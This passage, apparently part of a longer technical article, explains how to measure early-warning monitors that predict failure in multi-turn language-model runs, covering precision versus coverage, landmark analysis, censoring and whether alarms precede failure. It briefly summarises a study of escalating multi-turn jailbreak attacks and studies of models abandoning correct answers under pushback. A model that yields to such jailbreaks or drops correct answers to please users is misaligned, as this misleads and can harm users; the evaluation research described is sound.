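# Early-warning alarms that fire rarely but reliably: measuring the failure rate among flagged runs

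## Threshold alarms, precision and coverage

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, increasingly work in many steps. A booking assistant exchanges a dozen messages with a customer who needs a hotel and a train. A coding agent, which is a language model that can run commands and edit files, works through a software project until it submits a fix for a reported bug. Some of these attempts fail, and often nobody finds out until the end. To warn of failure sooner, a separate program called a monitor follows the attempt as it runs and raises an alarm when failure looks likely, so that someone can stop the attempt, restart it or pass it to a human.

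Some of these alarms rarely go off but are nearly always right when they do. They are awkward to judge because an alarm can be that accurate and still miss many of the failures.

Threshold alarms are older than language models. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, tracked economic indicators such as exports and treated a value beyond a set threshold as a signal that a currency crisis might follow within 24 months. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, extended that system at the US Federal Reserve and stressed that it was meant to identify countries that need a closer look.

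### From a score to an alarm

A run is one conversation, or one attempt at a task, from the first turn to the last. Papers also call this a trajectory or an episode. A turn is one step of the run, either a message and its reply or an action and its result.

*TRACER* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for booking dialogues. After every turn, a monitor uses the dialogue so far to estimate the chance that the whole dialogue will end in failure. If the estimate exceeds a threshold that the designers fixed beforehand, the system triggers a recovery step. Each dialogue gets a single label, failed or successful, when it ends, so nobody has to label individual turns.

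In symbols, let sₜ be the score at turn t and τ the threshold. The alarm turn of a run is

A = min { t : sₜ ≥ τ },

the first turn at which the score reaches the threshold. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, set the first alarm to infinity for a run whose score never gets there, which is a convenient convention. With τ = 0.8, a run with the scores 0.20, 0.35, 0.83 and 0.60 has its alarm at turn 3. The drop at turn 4 changes nothing. A run is flagged by turn t if A ≤ t, so a flagged run stays flagged.

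What goes into the score varies a good deal. Nourbakhsh and colleagues combine the text of the booking details collected so far with simple counts, such as how many of those details have changed back and forth. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, use a small language model that reads the coding problem and the agent's most recent steps. De Negri and colleagues read the activations of the model itself, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. Even the meaning of the score can differ. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, estimate the chance of failure within the next two turns instead of by the end of the run:

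1 − S(t + 2) / S(t),

where S(t) is the estimated probability that the conversation is still free of error after turn t. If S falls from 0.80 to 0.60 over two turns, the score is 25%.

The rule for turning scores into an alarm can also be more complex than a single threshold. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, set a separate threshold for each of the first six rounds. Wang and colleagues skip the noisy opening steps, then raise an alarm only after several votes for failure, either in total or in a row. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, treat a plain threshold as the simplest option and train a policy that decides at each turn whether to alert or wait.

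Grading any of these monitors requires knowing the turn of each run's first alarm, if there was one, and the run's final outcome. If an alarm stops a run, nobody learns whether that run would have failed. Researchers therefore often grade a monitor on recorded runs that were allowed to finish, and work out afterwards when the alarms would have fired.

### What counts as failure

For coding agents, failure usually means an unsolved task. In *Continue or Restart?* (2026), a run is one attempt by an agent to resolve one reported issue in a software project. When the agent finishes, the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) applies the agent's changes to the code and runs the tests, and the run either passes or fails.

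Dialogues are messier, and the failures Baidya and colleagues study include customer-support chats that leave the problem unresolved, booking dialogues stuck in repetition, and persuasion chats that end without a clear commitment to donate. In their agent tasks, agents also fail by making wrong calls to software tools or quitting before meeting the goal.

A run can also count as a failure when the model abandons a correct answer. Li and colleagues keep only conversations in which the model first answers a question correctly, then send up to eight follow-ups that push against the answer, for instance by appealing to emotion or invoking experts. The run fails in the first round in which the model departs from its correct answer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) argues for separating cases in which the model switches to a wrong answer from those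 in which it stops defending the correct one but commits to no answer. The definition of failure affects how an alarm is scored, because a wider definition raises the number of failing runs and can turn a false alarm into a correct one without any change to the monitor.

De Negri and colleagues study repetition loops, in which a model repeats a pattern until it reaches its limit on tokens (the words and word fragments it writes in). Each step is a single token within one response rather than a turn, but the score, threshold and first alarm work the same way. It is harder to tell whether an alarm came early for a failed test suite than for a loop or a reversed answer, because a failed test suite has no clear starting point like the first token of a loop or the first round of a reversal.

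### The two-by-two table

Take 1,000 runs of some agent, of which 300 fail and 700 succeed. The figures are invented and come from no study; round numbers make the arithmetic easy to follow. By the end of turn 5 the monitor has flagged 40 runs, and 36 of those go on to fail. Sorting every run by alarm and by outcome gives four cells:

| | Failed | Succeeded | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by turn 5 | 36 (a) | 4 (b) | 40 |
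| Not flagged by turn 5 | 264 (c) | 696 (d) | 960 |
| All runs | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Medicine uses the same table for diagnostic tests, with the disease in place of the failure and the test result in place of the alarm. The letters a to d follow *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a medical paper on judging such tests. All the basic measures are ratios of these cells:

| Measure | Formula | Value at turn 5 | Other names |
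|---|---|---|---|
| Base failure rate | (a + c) / all runs | 300 / 1,000 = 30% | prevalence |
| Precision | a / (a + b) | 36 / 40 = 90% | positive predictive value |
| Coverage | a / (a + c) | 36 / 300 = 12% | recall, sensitivity, detection rate |
| False-positive rate | b / (b + d) | 4 / 700 = 0.6% | 1 − specificity |
| Likelihood ratio | coverage / false-positive rate | 21 | |

Precision and coverage have the same numerator, the 36 failing runs with an alarm. Precision is this number divided by the number of flagged runs, which gives the failure rate among flagged runs, while coverage is the same number divided by the number of all failing runs. People often confuse the two, and the error is large when alarms are rare. Here, precision is 90% and coverage is 12%.

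The monitor flagged 4 of the 700 successful runs, a false-positive rate of 0.6%. This rate measures how often the monitor would disturb a good run. It is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is 4 of 40, or 10%.

The likelihood ratio connects these measures. Before any alarm, the odds of failure are 300 to 700, or 3 to 7. An alarm by turn 5 multiplies those odds by 21, giving 9 to 1, which is equivalent to the 90% precision. Precision also depends on how often runs fail. If the same monitor, with the same coverage and false-positive rate, ran on easier tasks where only 3% of runs fail, the odds before an alarm would be 3 to 97. An alarm would raise them to about 0.65 to 1, so precision would be 39%.

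Another common measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failing run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It averages over the whole range of scores, whereas a rare alarm fires only on the few highest.

As the runs continue, more of them cross the threshold. The counts below are cumulative, so the 90 runs flagged by turn 10 include the 40 flagged by turn 5.

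| Flagged by | Flagged runs | Failed | Succeeded | Precision | Coverage | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 5 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% | 12% | 0.6% | 21 |
| Turn 10 | 90 | 72 | 18 | 80% | 24% | 2.6% | 9.3 |
| Turn 15 | 160 | 112 | 48 | 70% | 37% | 6.9% | 5.4 |

In this example, the threshold stays fixed, and precision falls as coverage grows over time. Lowering the threshold would also flag more runs, usually with a similar loss of precision.

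### Words that change meaning between papers

"Coverage" is the easiest of these terms to misread. In selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer, it means the share of questions the system answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, pair it with "risk", the error rate among the answered questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) also calls coverage by a better name, "participation".

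In the example, an unflagged run can be treated as an accepted answer. By turn 5 the monitor has left 960 of the 1,000 runs unflagged, so in the selective-prediction sense its coverage is 96% and its risk is 264 / 960, or 27.5%. The same alarm thus has a coverage of 12% or 96%, depending on which literature's definition is used. Its precision is still 90%, and corresponds to what Zhang and colleagues call rejection precision, the share of withheld answers that were wrong.

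De Negri and colleagues use "coverage" differently, to mean the share of token positions that the monitor flags within some stretch of the failing responses. A monitor that flags every token of one long loop and misses nine short ones could score well on this measure. They call the share of failing responses with at least one alarm, which is coverage in the sense of the two-by-two table, the detection rate. Nourbakhsh and colleagues, in their booking dialogues, use "coverage rate" for the share of required details, such as area and price range, that the system has recorded so far.

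"Recall" normally means the share of failing runs that an alarm catches, and Wang and colleagues use it this way. Ruan and colleagues worry mainly about the harm of stopping a good run, so they use it to mean the share of successful runs that pass every check. On the invented figures, an alarm that catches 12% of failures would have a recall of 99.4% (696 out of 700) by their definition. Neither usage is wrong, but they measure different things, so it is safest to check the denominator before comparing recall across papers.

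### The puzzle of the turn-5 alarm

By turn 5 the monitor has missed 264 of the 300 failing runs, and several standard measures make it look almost worthless. Its accuracy, the share of runs it sorts correctly, is (36 + 696) / 1,000, or 73.2%, while a monitor that never raises an alarm scores 70%. The Youden index, a common summary measure in medicine, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or equivalently coverage minus the false-positive rate. It is 0.11 at turn 5 and 0.30 at turn 15, so on that measure the later, less precise alarms are clearly better. The lack of an alarm is also barely informative, since 27.5% of the 960 unflagged runs fail, compared with 30% of all runs.

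Of the 40 runs the monitor flags, 36 fail. A random selection of 40 runs would include about 12 failures.

The low grades are fair measures of the alarm's performance across all 1,000 runs. An operator who assumes that unflagged runs are safe will let 264 failures through. The 90% is the chance that a particular run will fail once its alarm has gone off. An operator who relies on the alarm only when it fires has 40 runs to look at after turn 5, though these figures don't show whether intervening would help them. The other 960 continue much as they would without a monitor.

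## The failure rate among runs flagged by a given turn

The 90% in the running example comes from a simple count. It needs three facts about every recorded run: the turn of its first alarm (A), its last turn (L) and whether it failed. Four of the 1,000 runs might look like this:

| Run | First alarm (A) | Last turn (L) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | failed |
| 2 | 5 | 22 | failed |
| 3 | none | 9 | succeeded |
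| 4 | 12 | 18 | succeeded |

The failure rate among runs flagged by turn 5 is the number of failed runs with A ≤ 5 divided by the number of all runs with A ≤ 5. This group includes runs 1 and 2 but not run 4, because run 4 raises its alarm at turn 12 and someone watching at turn 5 could not have known about it.

The analyst has to choose the turn before looking at the results. Reporting the highest precision across turns 1 to 30 selects partly for luck, which has a large effect when there are only 40 alarms. A sensible choice is a turn early enough for someone to intervene usefully, for example by handing a support chat to a human before the customer has to keep repeating themselves.

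Precision should be calculated over runs, not turns. Nourbakhsh and colleagues train and test on one example for every visible stretch of a dialogue, so a ten-turn dialogue supplies ten examples with the same label. That is reasonable for training a monitor but misleading for measuring the precision of its alarms. If one flagged run fails after 18 turns above the threshold and another succeeds after 2, precision is 50% by runs but 90% by turns.

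### Three failure rates

"The failure rate among flagged runs" can mean at least three things. N(…) is the number of runs that meet the conditions in the brackets.

The cumulative rate covers every run flagged up to turn t:

N(A ≤ t, failed) / N(A ≤ t)

The fresh-alarm rate covers only runs whose first alarm came recently, after turn s and no later than turn t:

N(s < A ≤ t, failed) / N(s < A ≤ t)

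The in-progress rate covers flagged runs that have not yet ended at turn t:

N(A ≤ t, L > t, failed) / N(A ≤ t, L > t)

The precision figures in the previous section are cumulative rates. The fresh alarms behind them get worse faster:

| First alarm in turns | Runs | Failed | Fresh-alarm rate | Cumulative rate at end of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 40 | 36 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 to 10 | 50 | 36 | 72% | 80% |
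| 11 to 15 | 70 | 40 | 57% | 70% |

The cumulative rate is an average of the fresh-alarm rates, weighted by the number of runs in each window, so the more reliable early alarms keep it high. An operator whose monitor has just gone off at turn 13 should expect a failure rate of about 57%, not 70%. Even if a monitor has a cumulative precision of 70%, its new alarms could be no better than chance. The table groups fresh alarms into five-turn windows because there are few at any single turn.

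The in-progress rate leaves out runs that are already over. Suppose 6 of the 40 runs flagged by turn 5 had already failed by then. Those 6 raise the cumulative rate, but no decision made at turn 5 can change their outcome. Of the other 34 runs, 30 fail, so the in-progress rate is 30/34 (88%), compared with a cumulative rate of 36/40 (90%).

That figure should be compared with the failure rate among unflagged runs still in progress at the same turn. Suppose that 10 of the 960 unflagged runs had failed and 50 had succeeded by turn 5. The comparison group is then the remaining 900 runs, of which 254 later fail.

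| Still in progress at turn 5 | Runs | Go on to fail | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34 | 30 | 88% |
| Not flagged | 900 | 254 | 28% |

Here the in-progress rate is close to the cumulative 90% because few runs end so early. If 30 of the 36 flagged failures had ended by turn 5, only 10 flagged runs would still be in progress. Six of those would fail, so the in-progress rate would be 60%.

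The cumulative rate is the right one for grading a monitor's alarms as a batch. The fresh-alarm rate is better suited to deciding what to do about an alarm that has just gone off. The in-progress rate suits a review at a fixed turn, when a supervisor checks all the open runs at once. Papers on monitors usually report something close to the cumulative rate, often over the whole run.

### Landmark analysis and immortal time

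Cancer researchers had the same problem when they compared the survival of patients whose tumours had shrunk with that of everyone else. A patient who dies in week 2 cannot show a response in week 7, so early deaths are counted in the "no response" group, and responders seem to live longer even if the response does nothing for them. Anderson, Cain and Gelber described this problem in 1983. It is usually called immortal-time bias, because a patient who responds in week 7 must have survived until then.

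Giobbie-Hurder, Gelber and Regan (2013), in *Challenges of Guarantee-Time Bias*, trace the problem to early studies of heart transplants. Patients in the transplant group had to live until a donor heart became available, while the comparison group included everyone who died waiting. The same bias may explain the finding that Oscar-winning actors live longer.

Landmark analysis is the simplest remedy. The researcher picks a fixed time, the landmark, and drops every patient who died or left the study before it. The researcher then groups the remaining patients by what has happened to them up to the landmark, keeps those groups fixed, and counts follow-up time from the landmark. *Early objective response to avelumab treatment is associated with improved overall survival*, a study of a skin cancer drug, sets landmarks at weeks 7 and 13. The week-7 landmark covers responses up to the first tumour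 assessment. A response in week 9 counts as no response at the week-7 landmark, just as run 4 above counts as unflagged at turn 5.

The correction can change a study's conclusion. Giobbie-Hurder and colleagues reanalysed a breast cancer trial to see whether women whose periods stopped during the first 15 to 18 months had fewer relapses and deaths. Among women with oestrogen-receptor-negative tumours, a naive comparison put their risk at 0.56 times that of the other women, apparently strong protection. With a landmark at 18 months, the ratio was 1.38, with no clear difference in either direction. Among women with receptor-positive tumours, who relapse later, the ratio rose from 0.45 to 0.61, so the benefit was smaller but still present. The bias was larger in the receptor-negative group, where many of the relapses and deaths came early.

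According to *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine*, one review of research on a US cancer database found that nearly 40% of the studies at risk of immortal time bias did not adjust for it.

The in-progress rate is a landmark analysis with turns in place of weeks. An alarm can go off at turn t only if the run lasts that long, so longer runs have more chances to be flagged. Suppose a monitor ignores the run and goes off at random, with a 2% chance on every turn, and that every successful run takes 10 turns and every failing run takes 30. The monitor will flag 18% of the successes and 45% of the failures. If 30% of all runs fail, then 52% of the flagged runs fail, so the alarm seems to raise the chance of failure from 30% to 52% even though it carries no information.

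This false signal disappears at a landmark of turn 5. Every run is still in progress, the monitor has flagged about 10% of the runs that will succeed and 10% of those that will fail, and flagged and unflagged runs both fail 30% of the time. By turn 15, all the successful runs have ended, so every run still in progress will fail, whether or not it was flagged. The monitor's precision among these runs is 100%, but only because no successful runs remain. The failure rate among flagged runs in progress therefore means little without the rate among unflagged runs for comparison.

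The bias can also make an alarm look worse than it is. In some studies, a failure ends the conversation while a success runs to the full length, so successes have more turns to set off a false alarm. A monitor with a 10% chance of firing at random on each turn would flag 57% of conversations that last eight turns but 34% of those that end after four.

Landmark analysis throws away everything that happened before the landmark, which leaves fewer cases, and the choice of landmark is somewhat arbitrary. A result at turn 5 also gives no information about turn 10. Van Houwelingen (2007), in *Dynamic Prediction by Landmarking in Event History Analysis*, addressed this last problem by fitting a prediction model at each of a series of landmarks, using only the people still at risk. For a monitor, that would mean a separate model or threshold at, say, turns 5, 10 and 15, each based only on runs that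 got that far.

The main alternative to landmarking is a joint model, which describes the changing measurement and the time of the event together. According to *Landmarking 2.0 (2021)*, landmarking needs no special software and no assumptions about how the measurement evolves, but it uses the data less efficiently than a joint model that fits well.

Landmark studies often limit how far ahead they predict. In *Individual dynamic predictions using landmarking and joint modelling (2017)*, the prediction at time s covers only events up to time s + w, where w is the length of the window. Similarly, an alarm can predict that a run will fail within two turns or that it will fail eventually. If the run fails five turns later, only the second prediction is correct.

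### Runs that reach the turn limit

Most experiments stop a run after a fixed number of turns. A run that reaches the limit may have failed, or its outcome may be unknown. Survival statisticians call the unknown case right-censoring, meaning that the researcher knows only that the event had not happened when observation stopped.

The share of failures that reach the step limit can vary widely between agents. In the benchmark *PHREEQC-MCQ-200 (2026)*, agents have up to 24 steps to answer scientific questions by running a chemistry simulator. For the strongest agents, more than 60% of failures reached the limit. For a middle group of GPT agents, the share was below 10%, because they tended to commit to a wrong answer early. A weaker agent, Gemini Flash 3, reached the limit on 117 of 200 questions without giving a final answer.

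Suppose that 20 of the 36 failing runs flagged by turn 5 in the running example were counted as failures only because they reached a turn limit. If the limit is part of the task, as when a customer will not wait any longer, these runs are failures and precision is 36 in 40, or 90%. Leaving them out gives 16 failures in 20 runs, or 80%. Counting them as successes because nothing had visibly gone wrong gives 16 in 40, or 40%. The monitor is the same in all three cases, so readers cannot interpret a study's precision unless it states how it counts runs that reach the limit.

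Sometimes the task determines how to count runs that end without a failure. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward and end the run, or keep waiting for a larger one. The agent took the small reward in 14,025 of 84,540 runs. The statistical analysis treats the others as censored at step 20, but they are also successes, because the agent waited as long as the task required and received the larger reward. A conversation that researchers stop after eight turns is different, because the model might have changed its answer after the next message.

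When a run's outcome is unknown, survival methods still use the turns that took place. They estimate the hazard, the chance that a run fails at a given turn if it has not failed before. The estimated hazard at turn 6 is the number of runs that fail at turn 6 divided by the number that reach turn 6 without failing. A run that stops at an eight-turn limit counts in the denominator for all eight turns and then drops out, so nobody has to guess how it would have ended.

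### Checkpoints and run length

Many papers measure a monitor at fractions of a run instead of at fixed turns. Nourbakhsh and colleagues show their monitor the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each booking dialogue and get AUROCs of 0.666, 0.722, 0.811 and 0.819. These figures show how information builds up over a dialogue, but they are harder to use for an alarm, because nobody knows during a dialogue when it has reached 25%. The 25% point comes after turn 2 in an 8-turn dialogue and after turn 5 in a 20-turn one.

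Showing a monitor a fixed fraction of each run can also leak the outcome. If the monitor always sees a quarter of the run, seeing five turns reveals that the run will last 20. Where long runs usually fail, that is a strong hint that this one will too, but the hint isn't available in real use. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also test their monitor turn by turn, as an operator would use it.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, avoid the leak by using fixed turn counts. That leaves the problem of runs dropping out. Their largest collection has 80,036 runs of a coding agent, of which 79,929 are available at turn 2, 77,951 at turn 5, 63,657 at turn 10 and only 35,554 at turn 20. The AUROC of their predictor goes up from 0.64 at turn 2 to 0.75 at turn 20. Some of that increase could come from the change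 in the set of runs and not from better evidence, so the researchers also follow a fixed group of runs that all lasted at least ten turns. (Most of these AUROCs also reflect how hard each task is, a separate problem that a later section takes up.)

Length matters so much because failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour (2025)*, they were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer on average, depending on the agent and the benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates (2026)* found that failed runs were 14% to 112% longer for all 19 coding agents it covered. A monitor that does little more than count turns will therefore appear to detect failure. So will one that adds up contradictions or changes of topic, because these totals can only grow and a long run has more time to reach any threshold.

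But run length is an unreliable signal. When *Beyond Resolution Rates* compared different agents on the same task, the pattern reversed, and the agents that solved the task took about 10% more steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested simple length measures on customer-service agents. Step count alone gave an AUROC of 0.716, and transcript length gave 0.640. Transcript length scored 0.740 on airline tasks, where failing agents struggled on before giving up. On retail tasks it scored 0.456, slightly worse than chance, because failing runs there were a little shorter.

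In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to predict whether an attempt to talk a model into producing harmful content would succeed. One language model played the attacker, escalating its requests over up to eight turns, and another judged whether the attack had succeeded. Of 7,525 such attacks, 69.6% succeeded. They represented each conversation as a path through a space of meanings and measured the path's shape, including its total distance and average step size. Simple classifiers using those measures reached an AUROC of 0.991.

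Almost all of that score came from conversation length. An attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack used all eight turns, so a classifier only had to tell short conversations from long ones. Removing the turn count from the inputs did not change the score, because the total length of the path grows with every turn and carried nearly the same information.

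Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only conversations that lasted at least six turns and cut each to its first six. The AUROC dropped from near-perfect to between 0.65 and 0.70. Of the attacks the classifiers predicted would succeed, only 29% to 32% did, a little above the base rate of 21.9%.

Cutting every conversation to six turns in effect sets a landmark at turn 6, which changes which attacks are measured as well as the score. The 2,926 remaining conversations include nearly all of the failed attacks but only about 640 of the roughly 5,200 successful ones. Most successful attacks ended before the sixth turn, so the corrected figures describe the slow ones. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without equal lengths and treating the gap as a measure of how much length contributed. For a monitor, repeating the comparison at several early turns would be even better, because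 a landmark at turn 2 would keep many of the attacks that a landmark at turn 6 excludes.

### The time-to-inconsistency study

Li and colleagues apply survival analysis to conversations and report enough detail to calculate a failure rate among flagged runs. They used a benchmark of 700 questions in 39 subjects, from mathematics to law. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, faced up to eight rounds of the pushback described earlier, using fixed templates such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. The conversations contain 36,951 turns in total.

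Let T be the round in which the model first gives up its correct answer. The hazard at round t is

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t),

the chance of failing in round t after holding out until then. The chance of getting through the first t rounds is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

This also explains the two-turn score from the previous section. Dividing S(t + 2) by S(t) cancels everything up to round t, which leaves

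1 − (1 − h(t + 1)) × (1 − h(t + 2)).

If the hazards in the next two rounds are 10% and 20%, the score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. The score is a landmark prediction, since it applies only to conversations that are still correct at round t and covers the next two rounds.

Li and colleagues estimate the hazards from the model's identity, the subject, the difficulty of the question, the length of the prompt and three measures of drift. The first measure is the difference in meaning between consecutive user messages. The second compares the new message with the whole conversation so far, and the third adds up the message-to-message differences over time. Of the several kinds of survival model they try, accelerated failure time models rank conversations best. In these models, each feature stretches or shrinks the expected time to failure. Given two conversations, the top models put them in the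 right order of failure about 87% of the time.

A sudden change between messages is associated with a much higher risk of failure. In one statistical model, GPT-4o's hazard with such a change is about 4.7 times its usual level. The follow-ups come from eight templates, so the measured change may partly reflect which template came next. For example, a message that suggests a specific wrong answer might be persuasive for reasons other than its distance from the previous message.

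Li and colleagues also conclude that accumulated drift protects a conversation, perhaps because the model adapts. Conversation length could instead explain this result. The accelerated failure time models use summaries of each conversation. If the drift total stops when the model fails, conversations that survive longer will have higher totals because they had more rounds to accumulate drift. The Cox model, another survival method, compares conversations at the same round and also finds a protective effect, so length may not explain all of it. But the paper elsewhere describes the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

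The researchers set an alarm threshold on the training data and tested it on 140 held-out conversations. (A fifth of all the conversations would be more than 800, so the test appears to cover a subset.) The model gave up its correct answer in 88 of them and kept it through all eight rounds in the other 52. The alarm went off before the failure in 76% of the failing conversations and at some point in 19% of the others. The corresponding rates were 62% and 32% for a simpler rule that raised an alarm whenever drift passed a threshold.

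These percentages are coverage and false-positive rate. Precision follows from converting them back into conversations:

| | Survival model | Drift rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, failed | 67 | 55 |
| Flagged, did not fail | 10 | 17 |
| Precision | 67 / 77 = 87% | 55 / 72 = 76% |
| Coverage | 76% | 62% |
| False-positive rate | 19% | 32% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The counts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. The base rate here is 63%, since 88 of the 140 conversations fail, so flagging conversations at random would give a precision of 63%. The drift rule's 76% is a modest improvement on that. The survival model's 87% is close to the turn-5 alarm's 90%, but the survival model multiplies the odds of failure by only about 4, compared with 21 for the turn-5 alarm. With the running example's base rate of 30%, a likelihood ratio of 4 would give a precision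 of only about 63%.

This alarm goes off in 55% of all conversations and catches three quarters of the failures, whereas the turn-5 alarm flags 4% of runs and catches 12% of the failures. Li and colleagues chose their threshold to balance precision against coverage, and a higher one might have made the alarm rarer and more reliable.

The 87% is a cumulative rate over the whole conversation. The published results don't give it by round, so a fresh-alarm or in-progress rate can't be computed from them. The first alarm came at round 3.3 on average in conversations that failed and at round 5.2 in those that did not, so early alarms were probably right more often than late ones, as in the running example. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a conversation that fails in round 4 cannot have its first alarm in round 5.

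Differences in conversation length probably lower the failure rate among the runs this monitor flags. Conversations in which the model never failed had eight rounds in which to set off a false alarm, while failing ones lasted 5.7 rounds on average. However, the grading is lenient about timing, because the score estimates the chance of failure within two rounds but an alarm counts as correct if the model fails at any later point up to round 8.

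A more serious doubt is whether the monitor used summaries of the full conversation. If it did, its score at round 3 would contain information from later rounds, much like a checkpoint set at a fraction of the final length. An operator could avoid this by recalculating the summaries at every round from the messages so far, and a test of the alarm should do the same.

The 52 conversations without a failure are known to be safe only for the eight rounds that the researchers observed. The alarm flagged 10 of them, and some of those might have failed in round 9 or 10. With longer follow-up, the 87% failure rate among these 77 flagged conversations could only stay the same or rise. The 63% base rate could rise too, and if the unflagged conversations failed at a similar pace, the alarm would look less informative even as its precision improved.

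## Whether the alarm comes before the failure

The turn-5 alarm would have the same 90% precision if it only went off after a run had gone wrong. Suppose each failure in the running example starts at an identifiable turn, such as the one in which a coding agent deletes a file it needs. Of the 36 failing runs flagged by turn 5, say 12 triggered the alarm before that turn and 24 triggered it on that turn or later. Precision is still 36 in 40, but only 12 of the 40 alarms gave anyone a chance to prevent the failure, and those 12 cover only 4% of the 300 failing runs.

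The onset is the point where the failure starts, and the lead time is the number of turns or tokens between the alarm and the onset. Late alarms are often the most accurate, because a failure that has already begun leaves evidence in the transcript.

### Classification, detection and warning

De Negri and colleagues separate three tasks for a monitor. It can classify a finished response as failed or healthy, detect a failure that is under way, or warn of one that has not started. A classifier is good enough for choosing which transcripts a person should read. A detector can stop a failing run before it wastes more time and money, but preventing the failure requires a warning.

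AUROC computed from each response's highest score doesn't show whether the alarm came before the failure, because that score may come from any point in the response. De Negri and colleagues showed this by altering the scores of three monitors. In one version they shuffled the scores within each response, which moved many high scores to the beginning. In the other they kept only the highest score. Both versions had exactly the same AUROC as the original monitors. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of healthy responses, the first alarm came before the onset in about 95% of flagged failures in the shuffled version, but in only 1% or 2% in the other. Nobody could use the shuffled version in practice, since it needs scores from later in the response.

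### The PREWARN protocol

To measure timing directly, De Negri and colleagues designed an evaluation protocol called PREWARN and tested it on the repetition loops described earlier. They gave three small open models, Apertus, Llama and Mistral, 3,630 prompts about mathematics, code, medicine and following instructions, and collected ten responses per prompt from each model. Responses could be up to 4,096 tokens long. In the main test set, between 3% and 9% of responses ended in a loop, depending on the model.

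The protocol starts by marking the onset of each loop. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, read every response that had reached the token limit, decided whether it was looping, and quoted the words where the repeated pattern first appeared. Human reviewers checked these annotations in the test sets. They agreed with 97% to 99% of the loop verdicts. They agreed less often with the exact starting point, leaving it unchanged in 74% of Apertus's loops, 87% of Mistral's and 92% of Llama's.

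Next comes the threshold. The researchers decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, for example on 5% of healthy responses, and pick the lowest threshold that stays within this budget on a separate set of responses. They then leave it alone for the test. (How well such thresholds hold up on new data is a matter for a later section.)

With the threshold fixed, the researchers find the first alarm in each failing response and compare its position with the onset of the failure. They report the share of failures with any alarm, the share of those in which the first alarm came before the onset, and the median distance between that alarm and the onset.

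These figures should be compared with chance, because even a random alarm sometimes comes before the failure. PREWARN uses a hypothetical monitor that flags each token with a small fixed probability, set to match the same false-alarm budget. Its first alarm came before the onset in 34% of the loops it flagged for Llama, 25% for Apertus and 17% for Mistral. These percentages differ only because the loops begin at different points, and a later onset gives a random alarm more time to come first. A monitor that gave early warning in 30% of the loops it flagged would therefore be worse than chance on Llama but well above chance on Mistral.

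### Early warnings of repetition loops

The main monitors in the study are linear probes, which turn a weighted sum of the model's activations into a score. The figures below are for "frozen" probes at the 5% budget. Frozen probes read the activations without changing the model. The researchers kept the new sources, competitive programming and medical questions, out of training.

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
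|---|---|---|---|
| Looping responses in the main test | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| Loops flagged by the probe | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Flagged loops with the first alarm before onset | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| The same for random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median first alarm | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |
| New sources: first alarm before onset | 46% | 20% | 12% |
| New sources: random alarms | 22% | 14% | 20% |

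In the main test, the probes gave warnings before loops began on Apertus and Llama, but on Mistral they mostly detected loops that had already started. On new sources, their alarms came before the onset less often than random alarms did. This drop affected all three models, and the median alarm came after the onset even for Apertus and Llama. Length may also explain part of the success on those two models in the main test, since their loops usually start after a healthy response would have ended.

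The researchers also trained "adapted" probes, which modify a copy of the model's layers to make the signal easier to read. This requires running the text through those layers a second time. In the main test, these probes flagged many more of the tokens before a loop but hardly increased the share of loops whose first alarm came early. They held up better on new sources, and for Apertus they warned of almost every loop, although there were only 24. Simple measures of repeated text did little better than random alarms, which makes sense, because a pattern has to repeat at least once before the measures can detect it.

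A much cruder rule, which raises an alarm only when a response reaches its last permitted token, had the highest AUROC on two of the three models. Its AUROC was about 0.999 on all three, because every loop runs to the limit and few healthy responses do. However, the rule never gives advance warning. On Apertus, its median alarm came 3,276 tokens after the loop had started.

This rule also has high precision. It flagged all 116 of Apertus's loops and about 0.2% of roughly 3,500 healthy responses, so about 94% of the responses it flagged were failures. The frozen probe flagged 5.6% of the healthy responses, so its precision was only about 37%. Anyone choosing between them by precision alone would pick the rule, even though it can't prevent any loops.

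The same conflict appears within a single probe when the budget changes. The precision figures here are approximate, calculated from the published rates.

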